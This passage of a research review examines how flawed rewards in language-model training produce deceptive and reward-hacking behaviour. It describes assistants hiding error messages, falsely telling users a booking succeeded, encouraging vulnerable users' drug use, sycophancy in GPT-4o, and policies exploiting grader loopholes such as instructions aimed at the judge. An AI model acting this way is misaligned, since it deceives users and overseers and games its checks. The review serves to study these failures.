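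When Wen and colleagues trained on true correctness instead, the models improved at the tasks and misled people far less often. This suggests that the flawed rewards caused the problem, rather than reinforcement learning in general. For APPS, however, the rewards did not come from human labels. The model was rewarded when its program passed the two easiest official tests, a rule Wen and colleagues designed to imitate how people check code. This reward correlated at 0.59 with the evaluators' verdicts, close to the 0.63 correlation between evaluators.

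Chandna, Fluri and Carroll raise a more serious objection in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, published in ICLR Blogposts, a machine learning conference's blog track. They examined the code and report that neither QuALITY reward model received the passage, so the reward models could score how plausible an argument sounded but could not check it. The model in training saw only the beginning of each passage, and according to GPT-4o, 86–88% of questions were unanswerable from that part. After training, it gave the same letter, either A or B, about 98% of the time.

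Chandna and colleagues reran the experiment with the general reward model, the full passages, a newer language model and some smaller changes. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas in the original setup it had stayed near 50%.

A separate run kept the newer language model but, like the original experiment, shortened the passages and hid them from the reward model. Accuracy stayed near chance but no longer fell as the reward rose, so the missing text can't be the only cause of the original result.

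They did not repeat the human evaluation or the training on APPS, where about a third of the problem descriptions were also cut short. Wen and colleagues replied that limited information is part of a realistic evaluation. Their finding that people approved more wrong outputs still holds for the models they trained, but on QuALITY the hidden passages explain it at least as well as labellers' mistakes do.

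### Judging only what is visible

Labellers can also lack information about what a model did. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyses labellers who reason sensibly from an incomplete view. In its main example, an assistant installs graphics drivers and may then try to install CUDA, a package that needs them. The labeller sees only a log, and the assistant can suppress error messages. If the log mentions only the drivers, either the assistant stopped there or the CUDA installation failed and the assistant hid the error.

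If the labeller thinks these explanations are equally likely, both outcomes will look equally good to them, each worth the average of the two true values.

| Outcome | True value | Value to the labeller |
|---|---|---|
| CUDA installs | 11 | 11 |
| CUDA fails and the log shows it | −4 | −4 |
| CUDA fails and the assistant hides it | −5 | −2 |
| The assistant stops after the drivers | 1 | −2 |

If the installation works half the time, trying it with errors shown is worth (11 − 4)/2 = 3.5. Hiding errors is worth only 3.0, but to the labeller it appears to be worth (11 − 2)/2 = 4.5. Training on the labeller's choices therefore teaches the assistant to hide failures. Lang and colleagues call this deceptive inflation. If s is the labeller's suspicion that a silent log hides a failure, and r is the extra harm from hiding one, then hiding pays whenever

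s < 5 / (5 + r)

In the table r is 1, so the incentive would disappear only if the labeller were more than 83% sure of a hidden failure.

Too much suspicion causes a different problem. Suppose the installation works only 10% of the time and the labeller is 90% sure that a silent log hides a failure. The assistant should stop after the drivers, which is worth 1, but the labeller values this at −4.4. Trying the installation with errors shown is worth −2.5, and the labeller values it correctly, so training favours the attempt. Lang and colleagues call this overjustification, where the assistant accepts a worse result to make a better impression.

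Their Theorem 4.5 applies when each state of the world always produces the same observation. In that case, a policy that looks best to the labeller but isn't must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both, relative to a truly best policy that doesn't look best.

Everyone who reads the same log with the same beliefs makes the same mistake, so adding labellers would not help. When Lang and colleagues also told the learning algorithm what the labeller could see and believed, it learned the best policy in three of four test settings. In the fourth, the labeller's choices were consistent with several reward functions. The examples separate the effect of limited visibility from those of carelessness and ignorance, but their labellers are simulated, so the examples can't show how often real labellers face this problem.

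### Training on users' approval

Developers can also train on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings that users give. Unlike a paid labeller, a user reveals something about themselves in the conversation, and the model can adapt to it. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) tested this with users played by language models. The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which already had safety training, then repeatedly collected ratings and updated the model on them.

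When all the simulated users rewarded harmful answers, the model learned to give such answers within a few rounds. In one setting, it tried to book a ticket for a user who couldn't see that the booking system had failed. Users tended to rate it lower when it mentioned the failure, so it learned to tell them that the booking had succeeded, as Lang and colleagues' theory would predict.

Williams and colleagues then made only 2% of users in therapy-style conversations reward harmful encouragement. These users' background descriptions implied that they were gullible or dependent on the chatbot. The trained model encouraged them in harmful behaviour, such as drug use, and gave the other users appropriate advice. The result did not depend on telling the model outright that the users were gullible. It fits the formula for the optimal policy, which has a separate solution for each prompt, so feedback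 from the other 98% doesn't override feedback from the 2% if the model can tell the two groups apart.

This model scored no worse on public tests of sycophancy and toxicity than it had before training. Mixing in ordinary safety data did little to prevent the harm, even when it made up 75% of the training data. Filtering out conversations that an AI judge considered harmful often helped, but in the booking setting the model stopped lying about success and instead began talking users out of booking.

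This experiment isolates the effect of feedback better than most because the researchers controlled which users rewarded harmful answers. They also decided what those users would reward, so the experiment provides no evidence about how many real people would reward harmful answers.

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI finished releasing it on 25 April and began withdrawing it three days later. OpenAI's first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, said that the update had focused too much on short-term feedback.

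OpenAI gave a fuller account on 2 May in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The company said the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes to memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial alone, but the company believed that together they had weakened its main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

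A small calculation shows how this could happen. Suppose a sycophantic answer scores 1 point below an honest one on the main signal and 1.5 points above it on user ratings. If user ratings make up 20% of the total reward, the honest answer leads by 0.5 points. If they make up 50%, the sycophantic answer leads by 0.25 points, even though neither signal has changed.

OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and did not report a test that removed only the user ratings. Because it made several changes to the model at once, the case does not show how much of the sycophancy came from users' judgements. Those judgements also affected the decision to release the model. Some expert testers had felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI's release checks did not include a test for sycophancy, and the users who tried the model in advance seemed to like it.

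## Experiments with wrong answers on a fixed set of questions

Researchers can add wrong labels to an answer key themselves instead of looking for existing ones. They take mathematics problems with known answers, replace some answers with wrong ones, and train one copy of a model on the altered key and another on the original. If nothing else differs between the runs, the altered answers must have caused any gap in accuracy too large to be chance.

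This kind of training uses no reward model. The verifier rewards only answers that match the key, so the error reaches the policy exactly as the researcher wrote it. A labeller can prefer a wrong answer as soon as it appears in a comparison, and may prefer many different wrong answers to the right one. But a key usually rewards only one wrong answer, and only if the model produces it during training. The right answer and all other wrong answers get a reward of 0.

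### Why the choice of wrong answer matters

Suppose the right answer to a problem is 12, but the answer key lists 15, which the model already gives in 30% of its attempts. In a GRPO group of 16 attempts, there is a 99.7% chance that some answers match the key and others don't, so nearly every time the question comes up, training makes 15 more likely and 12 less likely. If the key instead lists 731, which the model gives once in a thousand attempts, 98% of groups contain no match, so all their rewards are equal and provide no training signal. On average, GRPO then pushes the model towards the key's answer less than a hundredth as hard as when the key lists 15.

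The share of wrong keys does not reliably indicate the share of wrong rewards. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, describes an experiment that used the model's own majority answer as the key. At the start of training, only 37% of the keys were right, but 92% of the rewards were. On questions with wrong keys, most of the model's answers were wrong but did not match the key, so the verifier correctly gave them 0.

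### Keys made from the model's own mistakes

Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, tested wrong answer keys that the model was likely to match. They started with mathematics problems that Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) had prepared for *Spurious Rewards*. Every key was supposed to be a wrong answer from the model Qwen2.5-Math-7B, and training on those keys had seemed to do surprisingly little harm.

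Zhu and Kang checked 20 of the "wrong" keys and found that eight were right. Some problems had several valid answers, but the original dataset listed only one. In other cases, the checking software had failed to recognise the same answer in a different form. They had GPT-5 Pro list every valid answer to each problem, used GPT-5 to check the keys against those lists, and inspected samples by hand. They removed 16.4% of the data, leaving 12,769 problems, and found no right answers among the last 100 keys they inspected.

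Zhu and Kang then trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO on different mixtures of right and wrong answer keys. With 10% of keys wrong, average accuracy on test problems was 1.5 points lower than with all keys correct. The drop grew steadily with the share of wrong keys and reached 9.8 points when all of them were wrong. The model trained on only wrong keys did no better than one rewarded only for putting its final answer in a box.

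They also measured pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. The model trained only on wrong keys beat the base model with one attempt but fell behind with more, by up to 6.1 points. Pass@k can show that right answers have become rarer even when the model's usual answer has not changed. A model that gives the right answer 10% of the time has an 81% chance of giving it at least once in 16 attempts. If training cuts that 10% to 2%, the chance falls to 28%.

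During training, the model earned an average reward 149% higher on wrong answer keys than on correct ones. Zhu and Kang call this a confirmation bias loop, in which training rewards the model for mistakes it already tends to make and reduces its incentive to try other answers. Part of the difference existed from the start because the wrong keys came from the model's own answers.

When the answer keys were random whole numbers from 1 to 1,000, accuracy fell to between 6.7 and 27.8 points below the base model's. Such keys should have had almost no effect because the model would rarely match them, but accidental matches might explain the drop. If a single answer in a group of 16 matches the key, its advantage is about 3.9, and this experiment had neither correct keys nor a KL penalty to counteract the effect. Nobody has tested that explanation, so it isn't safe to assume that implausible wrong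 keys are harmless.

Real datasets contain wrong answers too. BIRD is a set of database questions, each paired with an SQL query that should retrieve the answer. Zhu, Kang and colleagues reviewed the queries for 600 of its training questions, with a second person checking each correction, and changed 372 of them (62%). Five models with 32 to 685 billion parameters scored 5.7 to 12.1 points higher after training on the corrected set than after training on the original.

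This comparison shows how much human errors in a real dataset harmed the trained model, but not how they harmed it. A wrong query can teach the model a mistake, or the model may learn nothing from the question because no sampled answer ever matches the query. Training on just the 228 questions that needed no correction would help separate these effects, but Zhu and Kang compared only the full sets.

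### Reversing the reward

Lv, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit*, seem to reach the opposite conclusion. They picked questions at random and reversed every reward on them, so that right answers earned 0 and wrong answers earned 1. With 40% of questions reversed, Qwen-2.5-7B's score on MATH-500 still rose from about 5% to a peak of 72.02%, compared with 75.85% when all rewards were correct. Training collapsed when 50% of questions were reversed.

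These errors were random, because every question had the same chance of reversal. The correct rewards on 60% of questions outweighed the reversed ones on 40%, so the net signal was still in the right direction, at about a fifth of its full strength. With 50% of rewards reversed, there was no net signal. Rad, Filom and colleagues derive a more general version of this rule for GRPO in *Rate or Fate?*. In their model, training improves the policy if the false positive and false negative rates add up to less than one, and makes it worse if they add up to more.

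The models also had little chance to learn which questions were reversed. In Lv and colleagues' experiment, accuracy levelled off within 150 steps of 128 problems each, when the model had seen at most about a third of the 57,000 problems. Zhu and Kang's model went through its problems three times. If the reversed questions had shared a recognisable property, as the questions in category S do, a model could have learned to answer them wrongly and the others correctly.

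MATH-500 may also be an insensitive test for this model. In another run, Lv and colleagues ignored the answers and rewarded stock phrases such as "First, I need to". Accuracy still peaked at 70.21% before it fell, so much of the improvement from 5% evidently did not come from learning which answers were right.

The two results are closer than the papers' titles suggest. Reversing the rewards on 40% of questions lowered the MATH-500 score by 3.8 points. Zhu and Kang tried five variants of GRPO with half the keys wrong, including one designed to correct for noise, and all five scored 3.1 to 7.3 points below ordinary GRPO with correct keys. The results differ more at higher error rates. Reversing the rewards on 50% of questions destroyed training, whereas making every key wrong lowered the score by about 10 points. Reversal rewards every wrong answer to a question, while a wrong key still rejects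 most of them.

Gupta and Joshi also reconcile the studies by the type of error, contrasting random reversals with wrong answer keys that follow the model's own mistakes. They add that in a later experiment on programming tasks, reversing the rewards of just 10% of individual answers lowered scores by 3.0 to 4.7 points, while reversing up to 15% of whole groups lowered them by less than 2. Lv and colleagues had assumed that reversing rewards for individual answers, rather than whole questions, would only slow training down. The damage from random errors can therefore depend on how they are distributed.

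### Differences between model families

Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, used incorrect answer keys much like Zhu and Kang's. They replaced some of the right answers with the model's most common wrong answer, and trained Qwen and Llama models on mathematics, science and problems about graphs (networks of linked points).

Most models did nearly as well with up to 30% of the answer keys wrong as they did with correct keys. Qwen models kept improving on mathematics and science with up to 70% wrong. Llama models on those subjects, and Qwen models on graph problems, got worse once half the keys were wrong. Lv and colleagues had found a similar contrast, with Llama-3.1-8B falling to 0% on MATH-500 when rewards were reversed on only 30% of questions.

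Qwen's tolerance is hard to reconcile with Zhu and Kang's steady losses, but differences between the experiments may explain this. Rahman and colleagues describe Qwen as maintaining its gains, but it could still have done worse than it would have with a correct key. They also kept only questions that the model had answered correctly between 1 and 15 times in 16 attempts. If a model solves a question 12 times in 16, its most frequent wrong answer can't appear more than four times, so many of these wrong keys would have had a fairly weak effect on the model.

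Llama's training reward on mathematics hardly changed as the share of wrong answer keys rose, even to 90%, so the model was matching wrong keys almost as often as right ones. Rahman and colleagues conclude that Llama was memorising answers. An AI judge often found that the reasoning in Llama's correct responses did not support the answer.

To test whether this was a fixed property of Llama, they further pre-trained a small Llama model on about 52 billion tokens of mathematics, then fine-tuned it on worked solutions that spelled out the reasoning. With 70% of answer keys wrong, only models with the extra pre-training improved noticeably, and those also fine-tuned on the reasoning improved most. Tolerance of wrong keys therefore depends heavily on what a model has already learned. This is a reason for caution about the whole literature, because 44 of the 46 studies in Gupta and Joshi's survey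 that trained a model used one from the Qwen family.

### The dispute over random rewards

A model's improvement after training on a wrong answer key doesn't show that the key did little harm, because accuracy can rise even when rewards are unrelated to the model's answers. Shao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with such rewards, and its accuracy on MATH-500 rose by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards.

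They attribute the effect to clipping, a part of GRPO that limits how far one update can change the probability of a token. They argue that clipping favours whatever the model already does often, even when the rewards carry no information. Qwen often reasoned in the style of computer code, which happened to correlate with right answers.

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, attribute Qwen's gains from random or wrong rewards to contamination, meaning that the model had already seen the test problems. When given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest word for word in 54.6% of cases and gave the right answer in 53.6%. The figures for Llama-3.1-8B were 3.8% and 2.4%. Qwen completed none of the problems in a newer set. Wu and colleagues then generated new arithmetic problems and found that only correct rewards steadily improved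 performance on them. Random rewards made training unstable, and reversed rewards quickly made the model worse. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) builds on this work and hypothesises that uninformative rewards switch the model from reasoning to recalling stored answers.

The size of the gains is also in doubt. Wu and colleagues found that Qwen's base models did much worse when prompts used the official chat format, so some of the apparent learning only recovered accuracy the models already had without that format. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu similarly object that several papers, including *Spurious Rewards*, reported lower starting scores than official releases or standardised tests did.

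But contamination can't be the whole explanation. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) describes experiments with random rewards on training data that its authors believe Qwen had not seen. In *Mirage or Method?* (2025), random rewards helped both Qwen and Llama on some logic tasks that suited them, but failed on tasks that didn't suit them.

*Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) trained a checkpoint of the open model OLMo-2 on prompts that contained an instruction to solve a mathematics problem, followed by random tokens in place of the problem. A coin toss determined each reward. Accuracy on real problems rose from 20.5% to as much as 68.5%, and the same pattern appeared in Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. The training prompts contained no problem for the model to recall, so the instruction must have elicited useful behaviour that some of the random updates then reinforced.

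The mechanism is disputed, and there may be more than one. All these explanations imply that training can bring out an ability the model already has, even when the rewards don't identify the right answers. An improvement over the base model is therefore weak evidence that a wrong key is harmless. Comparison with training on a correct key is much more informative, and Zhu and Kang's reward for boxed answers shows how much a model gains from format alone.

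### Why filtering by pass rate keeps the harmful errors

Developers often drop training questions that a model never gets right, because groups of identical rewards waste computing power. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?*, found that the wrong answer keys removed this way are mostly harmless ones.

One study used SWE-Gym, a collection of real software problems. The model reads a description of the problem and writes a fix, which earns a reward only if it passes hidden tests. These tests serve as the answer key, and many reject correct fixes. One task was to add a warning that a feature would be withdrawn. The description did not specify the wording, but the hidden test accepted only the original developers' exact sentence. In one group of eight attempts, every fix added a warning. The two that reproduced the sentence earned a reward, and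 four others failed only because they worded it differently.

Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol examined each condition in the tests. A suspected error counted only if the tests rejected an actual alternative fix that followed the description. In a sample of 512 tasks, 74% of those that the base model never solved in eight attempts had such a flaw, compared with 20% of those it sometimes solved. The exact shares are uncertain, because two of the researchers, who had not seen the verdicts, both agreed with only 33 of 45 suspected flaws. The contrast was similar with labels from human annotators (61% against 21%).

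| Flawed tasks in the original set | Never solved | Sometimes solved |
|---|---|---|
| Number of tasks | 57 | 85 |
| Share of all tasks | 11.1% | 16.6% |
| Share of the groups that provide a signal | 0.9% | 19.5% |

Dropping the tasks that the model never solves removes 40% of the flawed tasks but only 4% of the signal that comes from flawed tasks. For example, the filter drops a question whose wrong key is 731, because the model never gives that answer. The model gives the answer 15 about 30% of the time, so a question with that wrong key looks moderately difficult and the filter keeps it.

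Zhang and colleagues then trained a model with 9 billion parameters on three equally large sets of tasks and measured its average improvement on two separate benchmarks. It gained 1.4 points from the original tasks, 0.9 from the filtered ones and 3.9 from the audited ones. With only three runs per set, the difference between 1.4 and 0.9 is little evidence that filtering made the tasks less useful. The audited set also contained more tasks that were difficult but solvable for the model, so removing misleading rewards may not explain the whole gain.

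The tests also erred in the other direction. At least 26% of the different fixes that passed them on audited tasks were wrong. New tests that caught about a quarter of these false positives made no detectable difference to the benchmark scores. This may be because the benchmarks' own tests also accept some wrong fixes, so a model could write fewer of them without scoring higher.

### Accuracy on the mislabelled questions

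These experiments mainly measure accuracy on separate test questions with correct answer keys. None of the main results shows how often the trained model correctly answers the questions whose keys were wrong, although the researchers knew which questions those were.

Training rewards give indirect evidence of how often models learned to give the wrong answers in the keys. When every key is wrong, the training reward is the rate at which the model gives the key's wrong answer, so the high rewards in Zhu and Kang's experiment show that their model did this often. Llama's results suggest the same, since with 90% of keys wrong, a model can earn a high reward only by giving wrong answers to many of the mislabelled questions. Qwen earned less reward as the share of wrong keys rose, but it is unclear whether it resisted the wrong keys or failed to match them. Lv and colleagues report only test accuracy,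 so their model's answers to the reversed questions are unknown.

Zhang and colleagues come closest to a separate measurement. They tracked rewards on the flawed tasks. For 20 of the tasks that the model sometimes solved, they also reran failed fixes with the faulty conditions switched off, and about 30% passed. These results show that training penalised fixes that may well have been correct, but they don't show whether the model became less likely to write them.

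None of these experiments confined the wrong answer keys to one recognisable category of questions. The researchers either chose the affected questions at random or took the errors wherever they occurred in a real dataset. To test the prediction for category S directly, someone could give every geometry problem a wrong key, leave the algebra keys unchanged, and measure accuracy on new problems of both kinds. Gupta and Joshi recommend that future studies report results by category.

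## When the error is tied to a feature of the answer

An error tied to a feature of the answer can become more common during training, because the policy can produce the misleading feature more often. By contrast, an answer key that is wrong on every geometry problem stays equally wrong throughout training.

Suppose a verifier accepts every right answer, but also accepts any answer that contains a certain phrase. At first, 40% of the policy's answers are right, and the phrase appears in 5% of both right and wrong answers. The verifier's false positive rate, the share of wrong answers it accepts, is therefore 5%. But answers with the phrase always receive a reward of 1, while other answers receive 0.4 on average, so training makes the phrase more common. The false positive rate rises to 50% when half the wrong answers contain the phrase, and to 100% when all of them do.

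If x is the share of answers with the phrase and c is the share that are right, the average reward is

x + (1 − x) × c

Raising accuracy by one percentage point therefore raises the reward by 1 − x points, which is 0.95 points at the start, when 5% of answers contain the phrase, and 0.05 points once 95% do. When every answer contains it, all rewards are equal and GRPO gets no training signal. This fits Rad and colleagues' rule that training stops helping once the false positive and false negative rates add up to one, because their sum here rises from 0.05 to 1 as the phrase spreads.

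### Delay, plateau and collapse

Egashira and colleagues studied this loop with arithmetic problems such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. A program can generate any number of these with their correct answers, so the researchers could measure true accuracy throughout training. They trained two models, Qwen3-1.7B-Base and OLMo3-7B, for 500 steps with a variant of GRPO. Then they repeated the training with verifiers that each made one kind of mistake, and tested the trained models on 500 new problems.

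| Verifier's mistake | Accuracy, Qwen | Accuracy, OLMo |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Accepts half of wrong answers at random | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Rejects half of right answers at random | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Rejects right answers that use a common mathematical format | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the right one | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Accepts any answer containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
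| Accepts any answer containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

Random errors mostly delayed learning, although OLMo still finished well behind when the verifier rejected half of its right answers. Systematic false negatives also delayed learning. When the verifier rejected a format, the models first stopped using it and then learned arithmetic almost as well as before. In an extreme version, the verifier rejected every answer in English, so at first almost no right answer earned a reward. Qwen learned to answer in Chinese, while OLMo inserted repetitive English words that confused the language detector.

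The policy can avoid such an error only if it can change the feature that causes it. Egashira and colleagues note that if a verifier rejected every answer to questions from one domain, the policy would get no useful signal and its performance on that domain could at best plateau.

Systematic false positives did more damage. With the 10% tolerance, the false positive rate was close to 100% by about step 50, and accuracy stalled because nearly every answer earned the same reward. The final scores may overstate what the models learned. Qwen's base model scored 20.6% with ordinary sampling and 53.3% with less random sampling, so part of its rise to 69.2% may have come from its answers becoming less random. After training with the tolerance, OLMo solved 70% of problems at least once in 16 attempts, compared with 76% for its base model.

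The two keywords had very different effects because the models learned the behaviour that went with each word. With "Certainly", they began their answers with the word and then usually did the sum correctly. With "python", they wrote Python-like code and made up its output. One such answer to the sum above was about −33.05, when the correct answer is 79.637. The same outcomes appeared across three random seeds and in a 32-billion-parameter version of OLMo.

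### Why the initial error rate did not predict the outcome

To explain the difference, Egashira and colleagues defined a trigger's conditional advantage. They took groups of answers from the base model, calculated each answer's GRPO advantage from a correct verifier, and averaged it over the answers that contained the trigger:

conditional advantage = average true advantage of the answers with the trigger

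For example, if two of four answers are right, each right answer has an advantage of +1 and each wrong answer has an advantage of −1. A phrase's conditional advantage is then +1 if it appears only in the two right answers, −1 if it appears only in the two wrong answers, and 0 if it appears in one right answer and one wrong answer.

They then trained OLMo separately with 51 faulty verifiers, each of which accepted any answer containing a particular three-token phrase. Each phrase had appeared in 5% to 15% of the base model's answers. Four of the runs showed the pattern.

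| Phrase that the verifier accepts | Share of answers before training | Conditional advantage | Accuracy after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| "to the result" | 12.1% | +0.27 | 68% |
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 2% |
| "add the first" | 5.1% | +0.21 | 72% |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 89% |

The first two phrases were about equally common at the start, so the two verifiers had similar initial error rates. But "to the result" appears in worked additions ("add 740.756 to the result"), while the model produced "reason step by" when it repeatedly copied out its instructions without answering. OLMo ended at 87.4% with a verifier that accepted half of all wrong answers at random, a far higher initial error rate.

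A negative conditional advantage did little harm when the phrase was rarer. A phrase that appears in 5.9% of answers is missing from about 78% of groups of four. Only right answers earn reward in those groups, and as the model learned to give them, "let me verify" became less common. "Add the first" was slightly rarer, but it occurred in good answers, so it became more common along with them until the false positives removed the incentive to improve.

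The initial error rate also doesn't account for which model will be trained. Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, which had already been instruction-tuned, never wrote "python", so the verifier that ruined both base models did not harm it. With the "Certainly" verifier, the same model did worse than the base models, and its accuracy collapsed under most tolerances.

The effect also depends on how often the verifier makes the mistake. When it accepted answers containing "python" only half the time, the models did not exploit the word and learned almost normally. One plausible reason is that a right answer always earns a reward of 1, so a model that is right more than half the time would lose reward by switching to a word that works only half the time. When the verifier accepted such answers 80% of the time, training was much slower but did not collapse completely.

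In another test, Egashira and colleagues halved the tolerance so that the verifier accepted approximate answers on only one side of the correct answer. This verifier accepted strictly fewer wrong answers than the two-sided one, yet the models ended up less accurate, with the largest drop in OLMo. Accuracy could collapse where it had only plateaued with the two-sided verifier.

Suppose, for example, that the right answer is 100, and the policy's estimates scatter by up to 5 on either side of the number it aims for. If the verifier accepts 90 to 110, the policy can aim for 100 and always earn the reward. If the verifier accepts only 100 to 110, aiming for 100 earns the reward about half the time, while aiming for 105 always earns it. Because the second verifier accepts errors in only one direction, training pulls the policy away from the right answer and towards overestimates, even though this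 verifier makes fewer mistakes than the first on any fixed set of answers.

These experiments separate causes well, but the researchers wrote every error themselves and used only one kind of arithmetic task. Real verifiers can have several flaws at once, and these flaws may depend on the question as well as the answer.

### Which loophole a policy finds first

AI judges also have flaws that nobody planted. Some judges of mathematical answers accept responses that contain no mathematics, such as stray punctuation, an opening phrase with no working, a bare assertion of correctness or text written as an instruction to the grader. A developer can find such loopholes by testing the judge, but the tests don't show which ones a model will learn to exploit during training.

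Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, tried to predict this from the judge and the starting policy together. Their measure is exposure, the number of rewarded answers that a pattern can expect in each training step:

exposure = answers per step × share of answers with the pattern × share of those that the judge accepts

In one run with 256 answers per step, 2.13% of the policy's answers contained a false claim of authority, and the judge accepted 61% of those. The pattern's exposure, meaning the average number of accepted answers per step that contained it, was 256 × 0.0213 × 0.61 = 3.3. The judge accepted another pattern 90% of the time, but only 0.59% of answers contained it, so its exposure was about 1.4. The policy exploited the first pattern, even though the judge accepted the second at a much higher rate.

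Without added training, the policy, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, gave only 19 such answers in the 174,760 responses Lyu and colleagues checked. They therefore fine-tuned it on its own correct answers, replacing some of them with 14 kinds of loophole answer. Each kind made up 0.3%, 1.2% or 4% of the examples, and the researchers rotated these shares across three versions of the policy, so how often the policy produced a kind had no built-in connection with how often a judge accepted it.

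The experiment consisted of 36 GRPO runs, with the judge's verdict as the only reward. Twenty-four runs covered every combination of four judges, hard or easy questions, and the three versions of the policy. Nine more tested three other judges on hard questions, and the last three used a policy whose fine-tuning data contained no loophole answers. A pattern counted as exploited when the share of all test answers that used it, were wrong and were accepted by the judge rose by at least 5 percentage points in two successive tests.

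In all 12 runs where the policy exploited a loophole, the first pattern it exploited was the one with the highest exposure before training. That pattern was the one the judge accepted most often in 6 of these runs, and the one the policy produced most often in only 2. The policy exploited no pattern with an exposure below 1.92 within the 300 training steps. Above that level, doubling the exposure roughly halved the time until exploitation began.

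A judge's accuracy on ordinary answers was a poor predictor of whether the policy would exploit a loophole in it. On hard questions, the policy did so in all three runs with a judge that scored 97.9%, but in one of three with a judge that scored 93.3%. The more accurate judge was more lenient towards the patterns the policy had learned to produce.

Lyu and colleagues also made predictions for ten further runs before training. In six of these, the fine-tuning data contained only two patterns, in 3% to 3.8% of examples in total, chosen so that exposure and one of its two factors gave different predictions. The predictions based on exposure were correct in all six. In the other four runs, they used a rule to block one pattern, and exposure correctly predicted which remaining pattern the policy would exploit first in three.

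This is strong evidence that both factors matter, though the method needs testing on more than one small policy. The 12 runs started from only three fine-tuned versions of that policy, and loophole answers made up about a quarter of their fine-tuning data. Exposure scored 0.974 at separating exploited patterns from the rest, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, but the judge's acceptance rate alone also did fairly well, scoring 0.937.

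Exposure measured before training does not predict what happens after the first exploit. In six runs, the model later adopted a second pattern that the judge accepted more often, sometimes in place of the first. Once the first pattern fills most groups, the average reward is close to that pattern's acceptance rate, so only a pattern with a higher rate can gain on it. A developer who tests only the starting policy could miss this change.

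### Why hard questions favour loopholes

In these runs, the policy exploited loopholes only on hard questions. Lyu and colleagues called a question hard if the base model had solved it once or twice in eight attempts, and easy if it had solved it five to seven times. In 7 of 12 matched pairs of runs, the policy exploited a loophole on hard questions but not on easy ones.

GRPO's formula suggests why. An answer that is the only one accepted in a group of eight has an advantage of 2.65. If the judge accepts six of the eight, the mean is 0.75, the standard deviation is 0.433, and each accepted answer has an advantage of

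(1 − 0.75) / 0.433 = 0.58

When a false positive is the only accepted answer in its group, its advantage is about 4.6 times what it would be if five other answers were also accepted.

Early in the runs, the judges with exploitable flaws accepted about a fifth of all answers to hard questions and about two thirds of answers to easy ones. An accepted loophole answer earned roughly 2.6 times as much advantage on hard questions as on easy ones. The judges accepted loophole answers at the same rate, 14.7%, in both groups.

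Rejected loophole answers matter as well. Let a be the rate at which the judge accepts a pattern and q the rate at which it accepts the policy's answers overall. The pattern's average advantage is then about

(a − q) / √(q × (1 − q))

When a is 60%, this value is +0.96 if q is 21% and −0.08 if q is 64%. The same loophole becomes more common where the policy usually fails and less common where it usually succeeds. The hard and easy questions came from different mixes of two datasets, which could explain some of the measured difference.

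A response-dependent error can therefore depend indirectly on the category of question. Even if the judge has the same flaw on every question, the incentive to exploit it is greatest on questions the policy can't yet answer.

### Biases added to rubric judges

For open-ended work such as medical advice, developers often have an AI judge score answers against a rubric, a written list of criteria. No one can calculate the true score, which makes it hard to tell when a rising score reflects a bias. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, got around this by adding known biases to a judge:

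reward = ordinary rubric score + 0.5 × (1 if the answer has the favoured feature, otherwise 0)

The features were certain words, a particular layout, phrases offering a blessing, and praise for the answer itself. Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B with each bias on two datasets, VerInstruct for instruction following and HealthBench for medical questions. The model exploited the bias in six of the eight settings. They counted exploitation as starting once the biased and ordinary scores had clearly separated and the feature had become common among high-scoring answers.

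The starting point ranged from step 68 to step 478. It tended to come earlier when the feature was associated with successful answers. Wang and colleagues measured this association over the first 60 steps with an odds ratio, which is the odds that a successful answer has the feature divided by the odds that an unsuccessful one does.

| Dataset | Feature | Odds ratio | Step at which exploitation began |
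|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | Blessings | 1.02 | 68 |
| HealthBench | Certain words | 0.91 | 91 |
| VerInstruct | Certain words | 1.09 | 116 |
| VerInstruct | Layout | 0.86 | 301 |
| HealthBench | Self-praise | 0.57 | 460 |
| VerInstruct | Self-praise | 0.53 | 478 |

The odds ratio measures much the same thing as conditional advantage. Training towards good answers also makes the features they happen to share more common, and the bias then reinforces those features. Six runs are too few to establish a general law, but the order of the features stayed the same when Wang and colleagues varied the size of the bonus.

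Self-praise took the longest to appear on both datasets, yet it did the most damage. On HealthBench, the model scored 42.8 before training, 47.4 after training without an added bias, and 36.1 after training with the self-praise bias. On a test of instruction following, the corresponding scores were 31.7, 33.3 and 23.7.

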